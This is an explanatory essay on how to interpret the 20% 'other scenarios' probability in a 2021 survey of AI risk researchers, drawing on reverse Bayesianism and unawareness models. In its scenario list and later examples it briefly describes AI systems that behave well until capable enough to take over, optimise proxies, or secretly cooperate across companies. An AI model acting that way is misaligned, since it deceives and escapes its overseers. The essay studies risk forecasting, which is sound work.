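# "Other scenario" probabilities in AI risk surveys as a measure of recognized unawareness

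## What the 2021 survey asked and what "other scenarios" received

Some surveys of AI risk researchers list several ways AI could cause a catastrophe and add a final option, "other scenarios". In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett gave a list of this kind to people who work on AI safety and governance. Their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2021, reported a median probability of 20% for "other scenarios" and at most 12.5% for each of the five listed scenarios.

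It is unclear what that 20% measures. The specialists may have believed that the real danger might well be one that nobody had described yet. They may instead have had a specific scenario in mind that was not on the list. Or they may have put a number in each of the six boxes simply because it was there, in which case the sixth number reflects the questionnaire more than their beliefs about AI. If the first explanation is right, researchers should look for new scenarios. If the second is right, they only need to write up the ones people already have in mind.

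### The terms

The vocabulary is easier to learn on a duller subject, such as late trains.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. If 100 trains ran late last year and signal faults held up 30 of them, the probability of a signal fault given a late train is 30%. In symbols, P(fault | late) = P(fault and late) / P(late). The 30% does not depend on what share of all trains ran late.

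A threat model, or risk scenario, is a description of how AI could lead to a catastrophe. One example is a terrorist group using an AI system to design a pathogen. The claim "AI is dangerous" is not a threat model because it doesn't describe how the harm would happen.

Suppose the railway's delay form has boxes for signal faults, staff shortages and weather, and a last box marked "other". The last box is a catch-all option, and the probability an engineer enters there is the residual, which covers every cause not listed.

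Unawareness means not having a possibility in mind at all. An engineer forecasting the causes of delays in 1975 would not have assigned any probability, even zero, to criminals locking the timetable computers and demanding a ransom, because the idea would not have occurred to her.

Recognized unawareness is one step up from that. The same engineer may notice that every decade of her career has brought some cause of delay that nobody in the office foresaw, and she may reserve 5% of her forecast for another such cause. She cannot describe it, but she knows there is probably something she has not thought of.

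### The respondents and the question

Clarke and colleagues sent their survey to 135 researchers and received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. Some of the researchers worked independently, and the rest belonged to organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Montreal machine-learning institute Mila, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

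This group is narrower than those earlier surveys reached. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which describes the full paper behind the survey, compares it with two older ones. Müller and Bostrom questioned 550 people with various claims to expertise in 2012–2014, and Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,634 experts in 2016–2017. People who thought the subject silly may have ignored those surveys, which would have made the respondents look more worried than the profession was. That bias should be weaker among people who all work on AI risk. However, the results cannot represent AI researchers in general, and 60 of the people invited did not answer. The 56% response rate is still respectable for this population. *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), a list kept by the research group AI Impacts, itself one of the organisations surveyed, includes one other survey of safety and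 governance specialists, which received 44 replies from about 117 people.

The 2021 survey aimed to find out which AI risk scenarios specialists took most seriously. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the original scenarios. Critics had since attacked those, and other writers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts that were less detailed than books and lacked the peer review of journal articles. Clarke and colleagues thought that by 2020 it was no longer clear which scenarios experts believed, and therefore which ones deserved closer analysis.

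Respondents therefore had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then estimate the probability that each scenario was the cause. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or some other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have held, and the survey's definition of "due to AI" was broad. AI Impacts also notes that the survey's aim was not to estimate how likely such a catastrophe is.

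The 20% is conditional on a catastrophe occurring, so the absolute probability of a catastrophe from outside the list also depends on how likely a respondent thinks catastrophe is. According to Astral Codex Ten, respondents also gave an overall probability of AI-related catastrophe. The median was about 10% (about 5% for the next fifty years, and about 25% if nobody makes a directed effort at prevention), and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. If two respondents at opposite ends of that range both put 20% on "other scenarios", their probabilities of a catastrophe from outside the list would be 0.02% and 20%, a thousandfold difference.

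The five listed scenarios were these:

- "Superintelligence". A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of taking over the world, and the future ends up with very little in it that people value. The name comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. In the usual telling the speed comes from AI systems that help to build better AI systems.
- Part 2 of "What failure looks like", an essay of 2019 by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. The systems behave well for as long as good behaviour keeps them in use. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future.
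- Part 1 of the same essay. AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the things people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence. The illustration in Astral Codex Ten is a police robot, programmed to reduce the crime rate, which makes it as hard as possible for people to report crimes.
- War. Developments in AI bring about a war between humans, or make one worse, and the humans' deliberate use of weapons causes the catastrophe. One country might strike first, for example, because it expects a rival's AI to give that rival a decisive military lead.
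- Misuse. One or more actors intentionally use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside a war of the kind just described. Terrorists might build a bioweapon, or a dictatorship might use AI to detect and crush dissent for ever.

Clarke and colleagues chose these five scenarios because they had been the most prominent in earlier discussions. This was sensible, but the most discussed scenarios don't necessarily cover most of the possible ones, and the literature was young. The researchers said that almost every scenario except "Superintelligence" had come to people's attention only in the previous four years or so.

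### What the sixth option could hold

A respondent who typed a number beside "other scenarios" could have had several quite different things in mind.

One is an unlisted known scenario, which the respondent can describe but the survey did not list. In the railway example, this would be a strike, which every engineer knows about but the form has no box for. Some respondents to the 2020 survey described such scenarios in free-text comments.

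The probability given to "other scenarios" could also cover cases that fit no option cleanly, since a respondent who cannot decide between options may choose "other". Clarke and colleagues reduced some of the overlap by excluding from Part 1 any case in which "Superintelligence" or Part 2 also occurs, and from Misuse any catastrophe that came through a war made possible by AI. They wrote no such rule to separate War from the first two scenarios, so a war in which both sides lose control of their AI systems could fit more than one option. The options also leave gaps. If one AI system took control over thirty years, the case would fit neither "Superintelligence", which requires a quick rise, nor Part 2, which requires several systems. A respondent who read the definitions literally would put it under "other scenarios", but one who read them loosely would choose "Superintelligence" as close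 enough. The name "Superintelligence" added to the difficulty because Bostrom's book of that title contains many scenarios, and the researchers conceded in a footnote that naming the option after the book was probably a mistake. Clarke also acknowledged, in a 2023 reply to a reader, that the scenarios overlap.

The unforeseen part is the share of the residual that a respondent intends for scenarios he or she cannot describe. It corresponds to the engineer's 5% and is the only thing the sixth option could include that expresses recognized unawareness.

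Since there was a single box, the responses don't show how each researcher divided the probability among different kinds of scenarios. One who entered 20% might have meant 12 points for scenarios she could have written down on the spot, 3 for awkward cases and 5 for the unforeseen, while another who entered 20% might have meant all of it for the unforeseen.

### The answers

The published averages are ranges for the five listed scenarios and single figures for "other scenarios". The sums in the table's last column are calculated from these figures, on the assumption that the ends of each range are averages for actual scenarios.

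| | Each listed scenario | "Other scenarios" | Sum over all six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% to 12.5% | 20% | 72.5% to 80% |
| Mean | 15% to 18% | 25% | 103% to 112% |

"Other scenarios" received more probability than any single listed scenario, by 7.5 to 10 points in the medians and 7 to 10 points in the means. The five listed scenarios together received roughly three quarters of the probability, so these specialists, as a group, expected that a catastrophe would probably come from one of them.

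The listed scenarios received nearly equal probabilities, which surprised Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten. He had expected war and misuse to score higher than the more speculative scenarios, because people could do terrible things with AI before those scenarios became possible. Respondents leaned slightly toward their own fields, with those in government and policy more worried about war and misuse, and technical people more worried about AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. He estimated the difference at roughly 10% versus 15%, but said the graphs were hard to read.

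The scenarios received similar average probabilities, but respondents disagreed a great deal. Clarke and colleagues report that 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, 89% did so for at least two scenarios, and 64% for at least three. With a cut-off of 5%, the shares were 77% for at least one scenario and 51% for at least two. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The typical respondent therefore favoured some scenarios over others, and respondents differed on which ones.

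The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, was between 15 and 31 percentage points for every option, including the residual. The residual's range was therefore at least 15 points, which is wide relative to its median of 20%. "Superintelligence" was at the narrow end, with a quarter of respondents giving it 5% or less and a quarter giving it 20% or more. The mean absolute deviation, the average distance of an answer from the mean, was between 9 and 18 points for every option, and 13 for "Superintelligence".

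Clarke and colleagues give a benchmark for that last measure. If the respondents had split into six equal groups, each putting 100% on a different option, every option would have a mean of 16.7%. One sixth of the respondents would be 83.3 points above the mean and five sixths would be 16.7 points below it, for an average distance of about 28 points. Total agreement would give zero. The actual values, 9 to 18 points, are about one third to two thirds of the way from total agreement to complete polarisation.

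Respondents also rated their confidence in their answers on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant they had picked answers at random and 6 meant they were as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die. The median rating was 2. Low confidence is not the same as recognized unawareness. Someone may be very unsure how to divide probability between war and misuse yet convinced that the list of scenarios is complete, and the reverse is also possible.

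Clarke also checked whether respondents who favoured one scenario tended to favour another, and reported only weak correlations between some pairs. The survey instructions may have weakened these correlations, since respondents were not supposed to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

### Why the medians fall short of 100

If the six options cover every possibility and do not overlap, each person's probabilities for them should total 100%. The six medians need not total 100%, so their sum of at most 80% does not indicate an error.

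Medians can total less than 100 even when each person's answers total 100. For example, if one person answers 80, 10 and 10, a second answers 10, 80 and 10, and a third answers 10, 10 and 80, the median for each option is 10 and the medians total only 30. The means are 33.3 each and total 100, as means must when every respondent answers every question and every set of answers totals 100. The median falls below the mean when most people give an option a low number and a few give it a high one, which is the pattern in the survey.

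"Superintelligence" and the two parts of "What failure looks like" all describe misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend. Their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%, but when Clarke and colleagues added each respondent's three answers and then took the median of the totals, the result was 50%. The same effect explains the difference. In the imaginary group, the totals for the first two options are 90, 90 and 20, so the median total is 90, although the two separate medians add up to 20. The 50% is therefore the right measure of the weight a typical respondent gave to misalignment as a whole. If each respondent's answers totalled 100, the typical respondent left the other 50% for war, misuse and "other scenarios" combined.

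Clarke and colleagues do not say in their write-up that each respondent's answers had to total 100, and the means give some reason to doubt that there was such a rule. If everyone had answered all six options and each person's answers had totalled 100, the six means would also total 100, but they total at least 103. Rounding could just account for 3 extra points if all six means had been rounded up by the maximum of half a point. It is more likely that some respondents left options blank. A person who skips War and divides 100 points among the other five options raises the averages for those five without lowering the average for War, which includes only people who answered it. Some people's answers may also not have totalled 100, and the means cannot show which explanation is correct.

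The median of 20% slightly understates the share given to "other scenarios." When the six medians are scaled to total 100%, it becomes 25–28%. The mean is 25% as published, or 22–24% after the same scaling. The published figures don't support an estimate much more precise than between a fifth and a little over a quarter.

### How the figures have travelled

The day after the post appeared, a reader who maintains a database of existential risk estimates added the six medians to it, including the 20% for "other scenarios". This put the 20% in the same column as the medians for War and Misuse, as if it were also the probability of one definite kind of event.

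Another reader, Maxime Riché, used the percentages in 2023 to compare the importance of whole fields of work, and asked whether research on cooperation could really be only half as valuable as research on hard alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the results could support this comparison, because the respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work can reduce several risks at once. Better cooperation, for example, might make both war and misalignment less likely. Riché replied that uncertainty is a poor reason to discard a survey unless somebody has more reliable information, and that the misalignment scenarios did not seem to overlap much with war and misuse. His argument is reasonable for the listed scenarios, but it applies poorly to the "other scenarios" category, which has no description that would let a reader match it to any field of work.

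Clarke and colleagues concluded that researchers put substantial credence on "other scenarios". They recommended closer analysis of the neglected scenarios on their list and more effort to think up new ones. They advised readers to take the findings cautiously, and wrote that they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* is an abbreviated version of the results. The researchers said they might publish the full version later, and offered it to people who explained why they wanted it. Astral Codex Ten drew on the full paper and described it as not public. It seems not to have been published since. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, lists later posts that link to the abbreviated one. The list extends to August 2023 and includes an October 2021 post on lessons from running the survey, but no complete set of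 results. When AI Impacts catalogued the survey in May 2023, it quoted the abbreviated post.

The abbreviated version omits the details that would help most in interpreting the residual. It has no quartiles for "other scenarios" alone, no count of how many people answered each option, and no individual answers. Individual answers would show whether the respondents who described a missing scenario in the comments also gave "other scenarios" the highest probabilities. If they did, much of the 20% would probably belong to scenarios that somebody could already describe. If the highest probabilities came from people who left no comment, unforeseen scenarios would be a more plausible explanation, though those respondents may just have been in a hurry.

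## The view that the residual measures recognized unawareness

Clarke and colleagues call for more horizon scanning, a deliberate search for new risk scenarios. This call makes most sense if at least part of the 20% for "other scenarios" reflects recognized unawareness.

### Why specialists would expect missing scenarios

The 2020 respondents had seen most of the listed scenarios become prominent within about four years. A 2016 survey that named only "Superintelligence" would have left the other four scenarios under "other", and in 2020 those four received, on average, more than half of the probability. A specialist who remembered this had good reason to reserve some probability for scenarios not yet listed. The comparison overstates the case somewhat, because people in 2016 already knew that countries fight wars and that terrorists use new technology, even though those ideas had received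 little attention.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin made the general argument in 2013 that someone who has repeatedly become aware of new possibilities should infer that there are probably more. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, finds this compelling and also addresses the puzzle of how anyone can give a probability to something she cannot describe.

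Schipper argues that people can estimate the chance of something new without being able to describe it. A research funder cannot estimate the chance of a particular discovery that it has never conceived of, but it can estimate the chance that its next project will produce something new rather than a variation on something old. In the same way, a specialist can give a probability to the statement "the cause of the catastrophe will be something nobody had described by 2020" without being able to name the cause. Schipper mentions existential risk research as a field that needs forecasts of this kind.

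So it is at least reasonable to hold a fairly strong belief about missing scenarios. Economists have also worked out how such a belief should change when someone discovers one of them.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Ordinary Bayesian updating handles information that rules something out. Suppose a railway engineer gives 60% to signal faults as the cause of a late train, 30% to staff shortages and 10% to weather, and then learns that the day was calm and clear. She drops weather and divides its 10 points between the other two causes in proportion to their existing probabilities. Signal faults rise to 66.7% and staff shortages to 33.3%, so signal faults are still twice as likely as staff shortages.

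Discovering a new cause, by contrast, takes probability from the old ones. Suppose the engineer starts with only two causes in mind, signal faults at 66.7% and staff shortages at 33.3%. She then hears for the first time of ransom attacks on timetable computers and gives them 10%. If she takes the 10 points from the two old causes in proportion to their probabilities, she ends with 60% for signal faults, 30% for staff shortages and 10% for ransom attacks.

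This is the rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø named reverse Bayesianism. For any two events E and F that a person already had in mind,

P_after(E) / P_after(F) = P_before(E) / P_before(F)

where "before" and "after" refer to the discovery of a new possibility. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, derived the rule from assumptions about how people choose between bets.

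Before the engineer hears about the ransom attacks, she thinks that a bet paying £1 on a signal fault is worth the same as a bet paying £2 on a staff shortage. Both bets lose if the real cause is a ransom attack. Learning that such attacks exist makes both bets worth less to her, but it gives her no reason to prefer one to the other, so she should still consider signal faults twice as likely as staff shortages.

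Sometimes a discovery does give such a reason. Karni and Vierø's first example is Columbus, who could plan for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a new continent. A continent between Spain and India surely makes reaching India less likely relative to turning back, but the rule would keep that ratio fixed. Schipper accepts that people may reasonably break the rule when a discovery overturns their understanding of the old possibilities, so the rule works best for discoveries that add new possibilities without changing how people understand the old ones.

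A bigger limitation for interpreting an "other" option is that this first model cannot represent recognized unawareness. The people in it never expect to discover a new possibility. Each time they learn of one, they add it to their list and treat the longer list as complete, however often this has happened before.

### A probability for "none of the above"

In the working paper *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014, revised and published in 2017), Karni and Vierø removed this limitation by adding an abstract outcome that means "none of the above". That outcome may stand for one undiscovered outcome, many, or none, and the person cannot know which.

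Their example is two drugs for the same condition. Doctors have used one for years, while regulators have only just approved the other, which did better in trials. Each drug can succeed, fail, or do something nobody has foreseen, such as cause an unknown side effect after a decade. That gives nine combinations, five of which include at least one unforeseen outcome. A patient can spread her probability over all nine. If she trusts the old drug's long record, she gives zero probability to every combination in which it does something unforeseen, and some probability to combinations in which only the new drug does.

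The probability a person assigns to the residual can affect her choices, which other people can observe. Suppose a patient would bet that a new drug is more likely to succeed than an old one, yet she takes the old one. These choices would contradict each other if success and failure were the only outcomes she had in mind. They make sense if she fears an effect she cannot name and thinks the new drug is more likely to have it. Karni and Vierø regard this pattern of choices as evidence that a person is aware of her own unawareness.

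Her choice depends on both how likely she thinks an unforeseen outcome is and how good or bad she expects it to be. Karni and Vierø represent each with a separate number, so someone can think the unknown improbable and still dread it or find it exciting. A survey respondent may not separate the two so clearly. A specialist who is especially frightened by the thought of an unforeseen catastrophe might write down a higher probability because of that fear.

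When a person discovers a new outcome, the model keeps the probability ratios among the possibilities she could already describe fully, as reverse Bayesianism requires. It also keeps the ratios among the possibilities she could describe only partly. In the drug example, if she thought a surprise from the new drug was four times as likely as a surprise from the old one, she still thinks so after discovering a side effect. But the model does not fix the ratio between the fully describable possibilities as a whole and the rest, so the total probability of further surprises may fall, rise or stay the same.

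Karni and Vierø give examples from history. Each time explorers mapped an unknown region of the Earth, fewer remained, and people could reasonably expect fewer surprises. The discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA settled some old questions but opened fields that nobody had suspected, so scientists could reasonably think they were more ignorant than they had supposed. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) later extended the framework to decisions over long periods.

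### A discovery worked through

For example, a hypothetical survey respondent assumes, as the 2020 survey asked, that AI has caused an existential catastrophe. She gives 50% to misalignment, 15% to misuse, 10% to war and 25% to "other". Then someone publishes a scenario she had never considered, and she decides to give it 10%. The table shows some ways she could take that 10% from her existing probabilities.

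| | Before | "Other" supplies the 10 points | "Other" stays at 25 | "Other" rises to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 50 | 50 | 43.3 | 40 |
| Misuse | 15 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| War | 10 | 10 | 8.7 | 8 |
| New scenario | not yet described | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Other" | 25 | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| Everything except misalignment, misuse and war | 25 | 25 | 35 | 40 |

If "other" stays at 25 and the new scenario gets 10, the total for the three old scenarios falls from 75 to 65. Multiplying each by 65/75 gives 43.3, 13 and 8.7. In every column, misalignment is five times as likely as war, and misuse is 1.5 times as likely as war. All the columns therefore obey reverse Bayesianism for the three old scenarios, although the residual is 15 in one column and 30 in another.

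The rule decides between the columns only if "other" counts as an old event. Suppose that when the respondent wrote 25%, she had in mind the event "the cause is something besides misalignment, misuse and war". She could state that event before the discovery, so the rule applies to it. The event was half as likely as misalignment before the discovery and must remain so afterwards. The new scenario is part of that event and accounts for 10 of its 25 points, which leaves 15 for whatever is still missing.

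Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, shows why no other probability can change in this case. The formula preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two old events. One old event is that something happens, which has a probability of 100% before and after the discovery, so every other old event must keep its probability too. Piermont also describes how to represent ignorance in this way, with an event that contains "that which is not yet understood" and loses a part with each discovery.

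The respondent may have meant her 25% only as a rough allowance for surprises, which she was prepared to revise if they proved larger or more frequent than she expected. In that case, the formula constrains only the three scenarios she could describe, and she could also choose the columns in which "other" stays at 25 or rises to 30. Karni and Vierø's 2017 model permits this.

In the last row of the table, "other" stays at 25, but her probability that the cause lies outside misalignment, misuse and war rises from 25% to 35%. She has concluded from the new scenario that the original list was missing more than she had supposed, and she expects the longer list to be missing about as much as she used to think the shorter one was.

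A constant residual is therefore compatible with learning. Specialists could give 20% to "other" in one survey, read several new threat models and give 20% again a few years later without being confused or stubborn. "Other" would cover less the second time, because some of the scenarios it used to include would be listed separately.

If AI can cause a catastrophe in only a limited number of ways, each new threat model leaves fewer to find, and the residual should shrink, as it would in mapping the Earth. But AI systems keep acquiring new abilities and people keep finding new uses for them, which may create ways to cause harm faster than researchers describe the existing ones. AI risk would then be more like discovering DNA, and the residual need not shrink. The theory is compatible with both views and doesn't settle which is right.

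Schipper analyses a family of rules that make the change in the residual exact. A person draws objects one at a time, and each is either something she has seen before or something new. After T draws that have turned up k different kinds of object, the probability that the next one will be new is

(α × k + θ) / (T + θ)

The number θ reflects how much novelty she expected at the start, and α reflects how strongly past novelties make her expect more. Suppose α = 0.25, θ = 1, and six draws have produced three kinds of object. The probability that the next draw produces a new kind is 1.75/7, or 25%. If it does, the probability for the draw after that is 2/8, still 25%. If it produces a kind already seen, the probability falls to 1.75/8, or about 22%.

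With α = 0.5 and the same history, the probability of novelty starts at 35.7% and rises to 37.5% after one more novelty. With α = 0, it starts at 14.3% and falls to 12.5% whether or not the next observation is novel. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed the α = 0 rule in 1838. Schipper proves that all of these rules satisfy reverse Bayesianism, so a residual can rise, fall or stay the same after a discovery without violating it.

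An existential catastrophe will not happen repeatedly, so its causes cannot be the draws in such a series. The scenarios that researchers propose each year could be the draws, but the chance that the next proposal is new is a different quantity from the chance that a new kind of scenario causes the catastrophe.

### Discoveries that also rule something out

News about AI risk often both makes people aware of a distinction they had missed and gives them information about which side of it is true. Reverse Bayesianism covers only the change in awareness. Piermont proposed a more general rule, extended Bayesianism, that covers both.

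In Piermont's example, a patient knows of three diseases that could explain his symptoms. He gives A a probability of 1/2, and B and C 1/4 each. His doctor then tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that the patient's tests exclude C2. The patient had never heard of the variants, so he had no probability for C2 to remove. Under Piermont's rule, he first divides the old probability of C between the variants, perhaps 1/8 each. Then he removes C2 and scales up the remaining probabilities proportionally, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as likely as B, but both have become more likely. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the discovery excludes nothing, so there is no second step.

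The same arithmetic can raise the residual in a survey for reasons unrelated to unawareness. Suppose the invented respondent again gives 50% to misalignment, 15% to misuse, 10% to war and 25% to "other". She then learns that misalignment comes in two forms, and gives 30 of the 50 points to the first and 20 to the second. When she learns that engineers have found a reliable way to prevent the second form, she removes its 20 points and scales up the other 80. Misalignment falls to 37.5%, misuse rises to 18.75%, war to 12.5% and "other" to 31.25%. Her residual has risen by more than six points, although she has learned nothing about undiscovered scenarios. It rises because the survey question is conditional on a catastrophe, so making one scenario less likely increases the shares of all the others.

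When a discovery bears on everything a person had in mind, even Piermont's rule requires only that she still think impossible whatever she thought impossible before. Piermont compares such discoveries to paradigm shifts. An AI example might be the realisation that systems built by rival companies can secretly cooperate. This could affect the probabilities of misalignment, misuse and war all at once, and no formula determines how much each should change.

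Merely becoming aware of an idea can also be evidence. In another of Piermont's examples, a card player thinks her opponent is irrational because his moves make no sense under the rules. She then learns that the game has two variants. She doesn't know which one he is playing, or even what the other rules are, but she now thinks it much more likely that he is playing sensibly. A new threat model can work the same way, and a respondent who reads one also learns that she had missed it. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont 2020) models people who reason about their own awareness like this, and contrasts the model with reverse Bayesianism.

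### From a coherent belief to a survey answer

The main objection to reading the 20% as recognized unawareness is compatible with all of this theory. Karni, Vierø, Schipper and Piermont describe how a coherent person's beliefs fit together and change, but they do not show that the number a specialist enters for "other scenarios" reports a belief of that kind.

In the theory, an observer can work out a person's probabilities from their choices. Karni and Vierø insist on this, and they admit only bets that somebody can settle once the truth comes out. It is hard to see how anyone would settle a bet on what caused human extinction. The specialists in 2020 were also not betting, but filling in a form that gave them no incentive to answer accurately.

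Choices like those of the patient with two drugs would be better evidence. Suppose a specialist believes a million pounds would do more against the listed scenarios if spent on targeted defences than on general precautions, such as the means to shut down any AI system quickly. If she would still spend it on general precautions because she worries about dangers nobody has thought of, her choice would show that she takes her own unawareness seriously. The published survey results don't include any such choices.

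The answers may also be incoherent, since the published means total more than 100%. And the theory is compatible with almost any result. A coherent person can give 2% or 60% to the unforeseen, so a median of 20% doesn't help confirm that respondents were thinking as the theory describes. They may have reacted to the number of boxes on the form.

Experiments give the theory partial support. In a discussion paper also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) confronted participants with unforeseen events in two preregistered experiments, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. Participants did not systematically depart from the rule of constant ratios. A later version, *Revising Beliefs in Light of the Unforeseen*, limits this result to cases where the new situation still contains elements of the old one. According to the article the team published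 in 2025, if a change of regime is possible, people eventually abandon their old model for a completely different one.

The 2020 paper also found that participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way to foresee one. They could fit a surprise into their beliefs once it had happened, but they had apparently set aside no probability for it beforehand. If most people are like this, a general habit of allowing for the unknown would not explain a high probability for "other scenarios". AI risk specialists may well be different, since new scenarios had been appearing every year and the questionnaire reminded them that the list might be incomplete. The experiments don't rule this out, but they are a reason to check for recognized unawareness rather than assume it.

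The survey's catch-all option is also broader than the one in the theory. Karni and Vierø's "none of the above" covers only outcomes that a person cannot describe, while "other scenarios" covered everything that Clarke and colleagues had not listed. Karni and Vierø point out that their mathematics also works for a traveller who suspects that she has forgotten to consider an outcome she knows about, such as a strike. She can define "none of the above" relative to the outcomes that came to mind, give it a probability, and revise that probability by the same formulas when she remembers the strike. A respondent who had a known but unlisted scenario in mind could have written the same 20% and later revised it in the same way.

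## The view that the residual holds known scenarios left off the list

A respondent could put 20% on "other scenarios" without believing in undiscovered dangers. They might know of one danger that the five descriptions left out and think it about as likely as two of the listed ones together.

Some respondents knew of dangers that were not on the list. Clarke and colleagues report that some researchers described their "other" scenarios in free-text comments. Most of these scenarios had no public write-up, and the rest had been studied in less detail than the five on the list.

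At least part of the residual probably went to scenarios that somebody could describe. How large a part is hard to tell, because Clarke and colleagues neither count nor reproduce the comments. Known scenarios may explain little of the 20% if 5 of the 75 respondents left a comment, and most of it if 40 did. Even a count would be a rough guide, since people with a scenario in mind may have left the comment box empty.

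Known scenarios outside the list were easy to find at the time. A few months before the survey, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) sorted AI catastrophes into five types. In one type, an AI system tries to do what its operators want but makes a catastrophic mistake. This fits none of the survey's options well, since "Superintelligence" requires hostile goals, Part 2 of "What failure looks like" requires systems that seek influence, and Misuse requires bad intent. In another type, AI systems faithfully pursue what humanity believes it values, but that belief is wrong. Aird called this classification a quick attempt, but thought both types might contribute substantially to the risk.

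In the survey, 69% of respondents also said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have come to think other scenarios were more likely to happen first. If so, they had particular scenarios in mind, some of which may have been missing from the list.

### The definition of catastrophe

The researchers counted an existential catastrophe as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The definition includes cases where humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

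A reader pointed out that the definition has an odd consequence. If nobody has built a highly capable AI system by 2050, and a nuclear war that year destroys civilisation when a well-designed system would have prevented it, the definition counts this as a catastrophe due to AI. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but that the instructions should have made this clearer and respondents may not have read them that way.

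The nuclear war in this example does not belong under War, because that option covers only catastrophes that developments in AI made possible. A respondent who understood the definition as intended would have had to put it under "other scenarios". The same applies to another easily imagined case, in which a world government permanently bans advanced AI out of excessive caution and so gives up most of what the future could have held.

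Suppose a respondent gives the five listed scenarios a combined absolute probability of 8% and all other harm from AI 2%. Given a catastrophe, "other" has a probability of 2/10, or 20%. If she notices that missed opportunities also count and gives them another 2%, "other" rises to 4/12, or 33%.

The broad definition can also lower the residual. Part 1 of "What failure looks like" covers cases where humanity permanently loses only some of its influence. If the extra 2% represents mild losses of that kind, which she would not have called catastrophes under a stricter definition, it belongs under Part 1, and "Other" falls to 2 parts in 12, or 17%.

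Another reader complained that the question lumped together too much AI and too little, which call for opposite remedies. The researchers answered that they were asking what experts thought would go wrong, not what to do about it. That is a fair defence of the survey as a whole, but it helps less with the sixth option, which would have covered both fear of an unknown kind of AI system and regret at never having built a good one.

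### Overlap between the scenarios

The scenarios overlap, as Schuett acknowledged in reply to a reader. A hypothetical respondent shows how much this could matter. She thinks that, if a catastrophe occurs, there is a 20% chance that the cause is a war without rogue AI, a 30% chance that it is influence-seeking AI systems without a war, a 20% chance that it is a war in which such systems take over, and a 30% chance that it is something unlisted. The survey had no box for a war combined with an AI takeover, so she must decide what to do with those 20 percentage points.

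| What she does with the mixed case | War | Part 2 | "Other" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it under both options | 40 | 50 | 30 | 120 |
| Counts it under both, then scales to 100 | 33 | 42 | 25 | 100 |
| Splits it evenly | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |
| Puts it under "other" | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Her beliefs are the same in every row, yet "other" ranges from 25 to 50. When it is 50, the extra 20 points do not reflect unawareness, since she can describe the mixed case in a sentence. Double counting would explain why the published means total more than 100, as would blank answers.

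### The one-hour rule

Respondents were asked to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Clarke's comment on this instruction doesn't make clear whether it applied to "other scenarios", and its effect on the residual depends a good deal on whether it did.

Suppose the one-hour requirement applied only to the five listed scenarios. A respondent who has never spent an hour thinking about war leaves War blank, although she would have given it 15% and "other" 20%. If she wants her answers to total 100%, she might add the missing 15 points to "other", as the place for everything she has not estimated, which raises it to 35%. Or she might spread them proportionally over the remaining options, which raises "other" to 23.5%. If she doesn't mind a total of 85%, "other" stays at 20%. Everyone in the sample worked on AI risk, so the requirement was easy to meet for Superintelligence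 and perhaps harder for War or Misuse.

If the rule also covered "other scenarios", it influenced who answered. A researcher who had spent months on her own unpublished scenario could give a number, but one who only suspected that the list was incomplete had not thought about any particular missing scenario, and would have left the box blank if he took the instruction literally. The 20% would then come mostly from people who had a specific scenario in mind.

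Blanks of this kind could raise or lower the median. Say five people would have answered 5, 5, 20, 30 and 40, with a median of 20. If the two with the lowest answers abstain, the median rises to 30. If the two with the highest answers abstain instead, it falls to 5.

### Ord's separate rows for "other" and "unforeseen"

The philosopher Toby Ord separated known and unknown risks in his book *The Precipice*, published a few months before the survey. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years from each of several risks, including AI, and put the total at 1 in 6.

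One row of his table covers "other anthropogenic risks", meaning risks of human origin that don't have their own row. It includes five that he names in the book: dystopian regimes, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. A separate row covers "unforeseen anthropogenic risks". The shares below are each row's estimate divided by the total of 1/6, so the 1/50 for "other" risks is 12% of the total and the 1/30 for "unforeseen" risks is 20%.

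| Risk over the next 100 years | Ord's estimate | Share of the 1 in 6 total |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 60% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 20% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 20% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 12% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |

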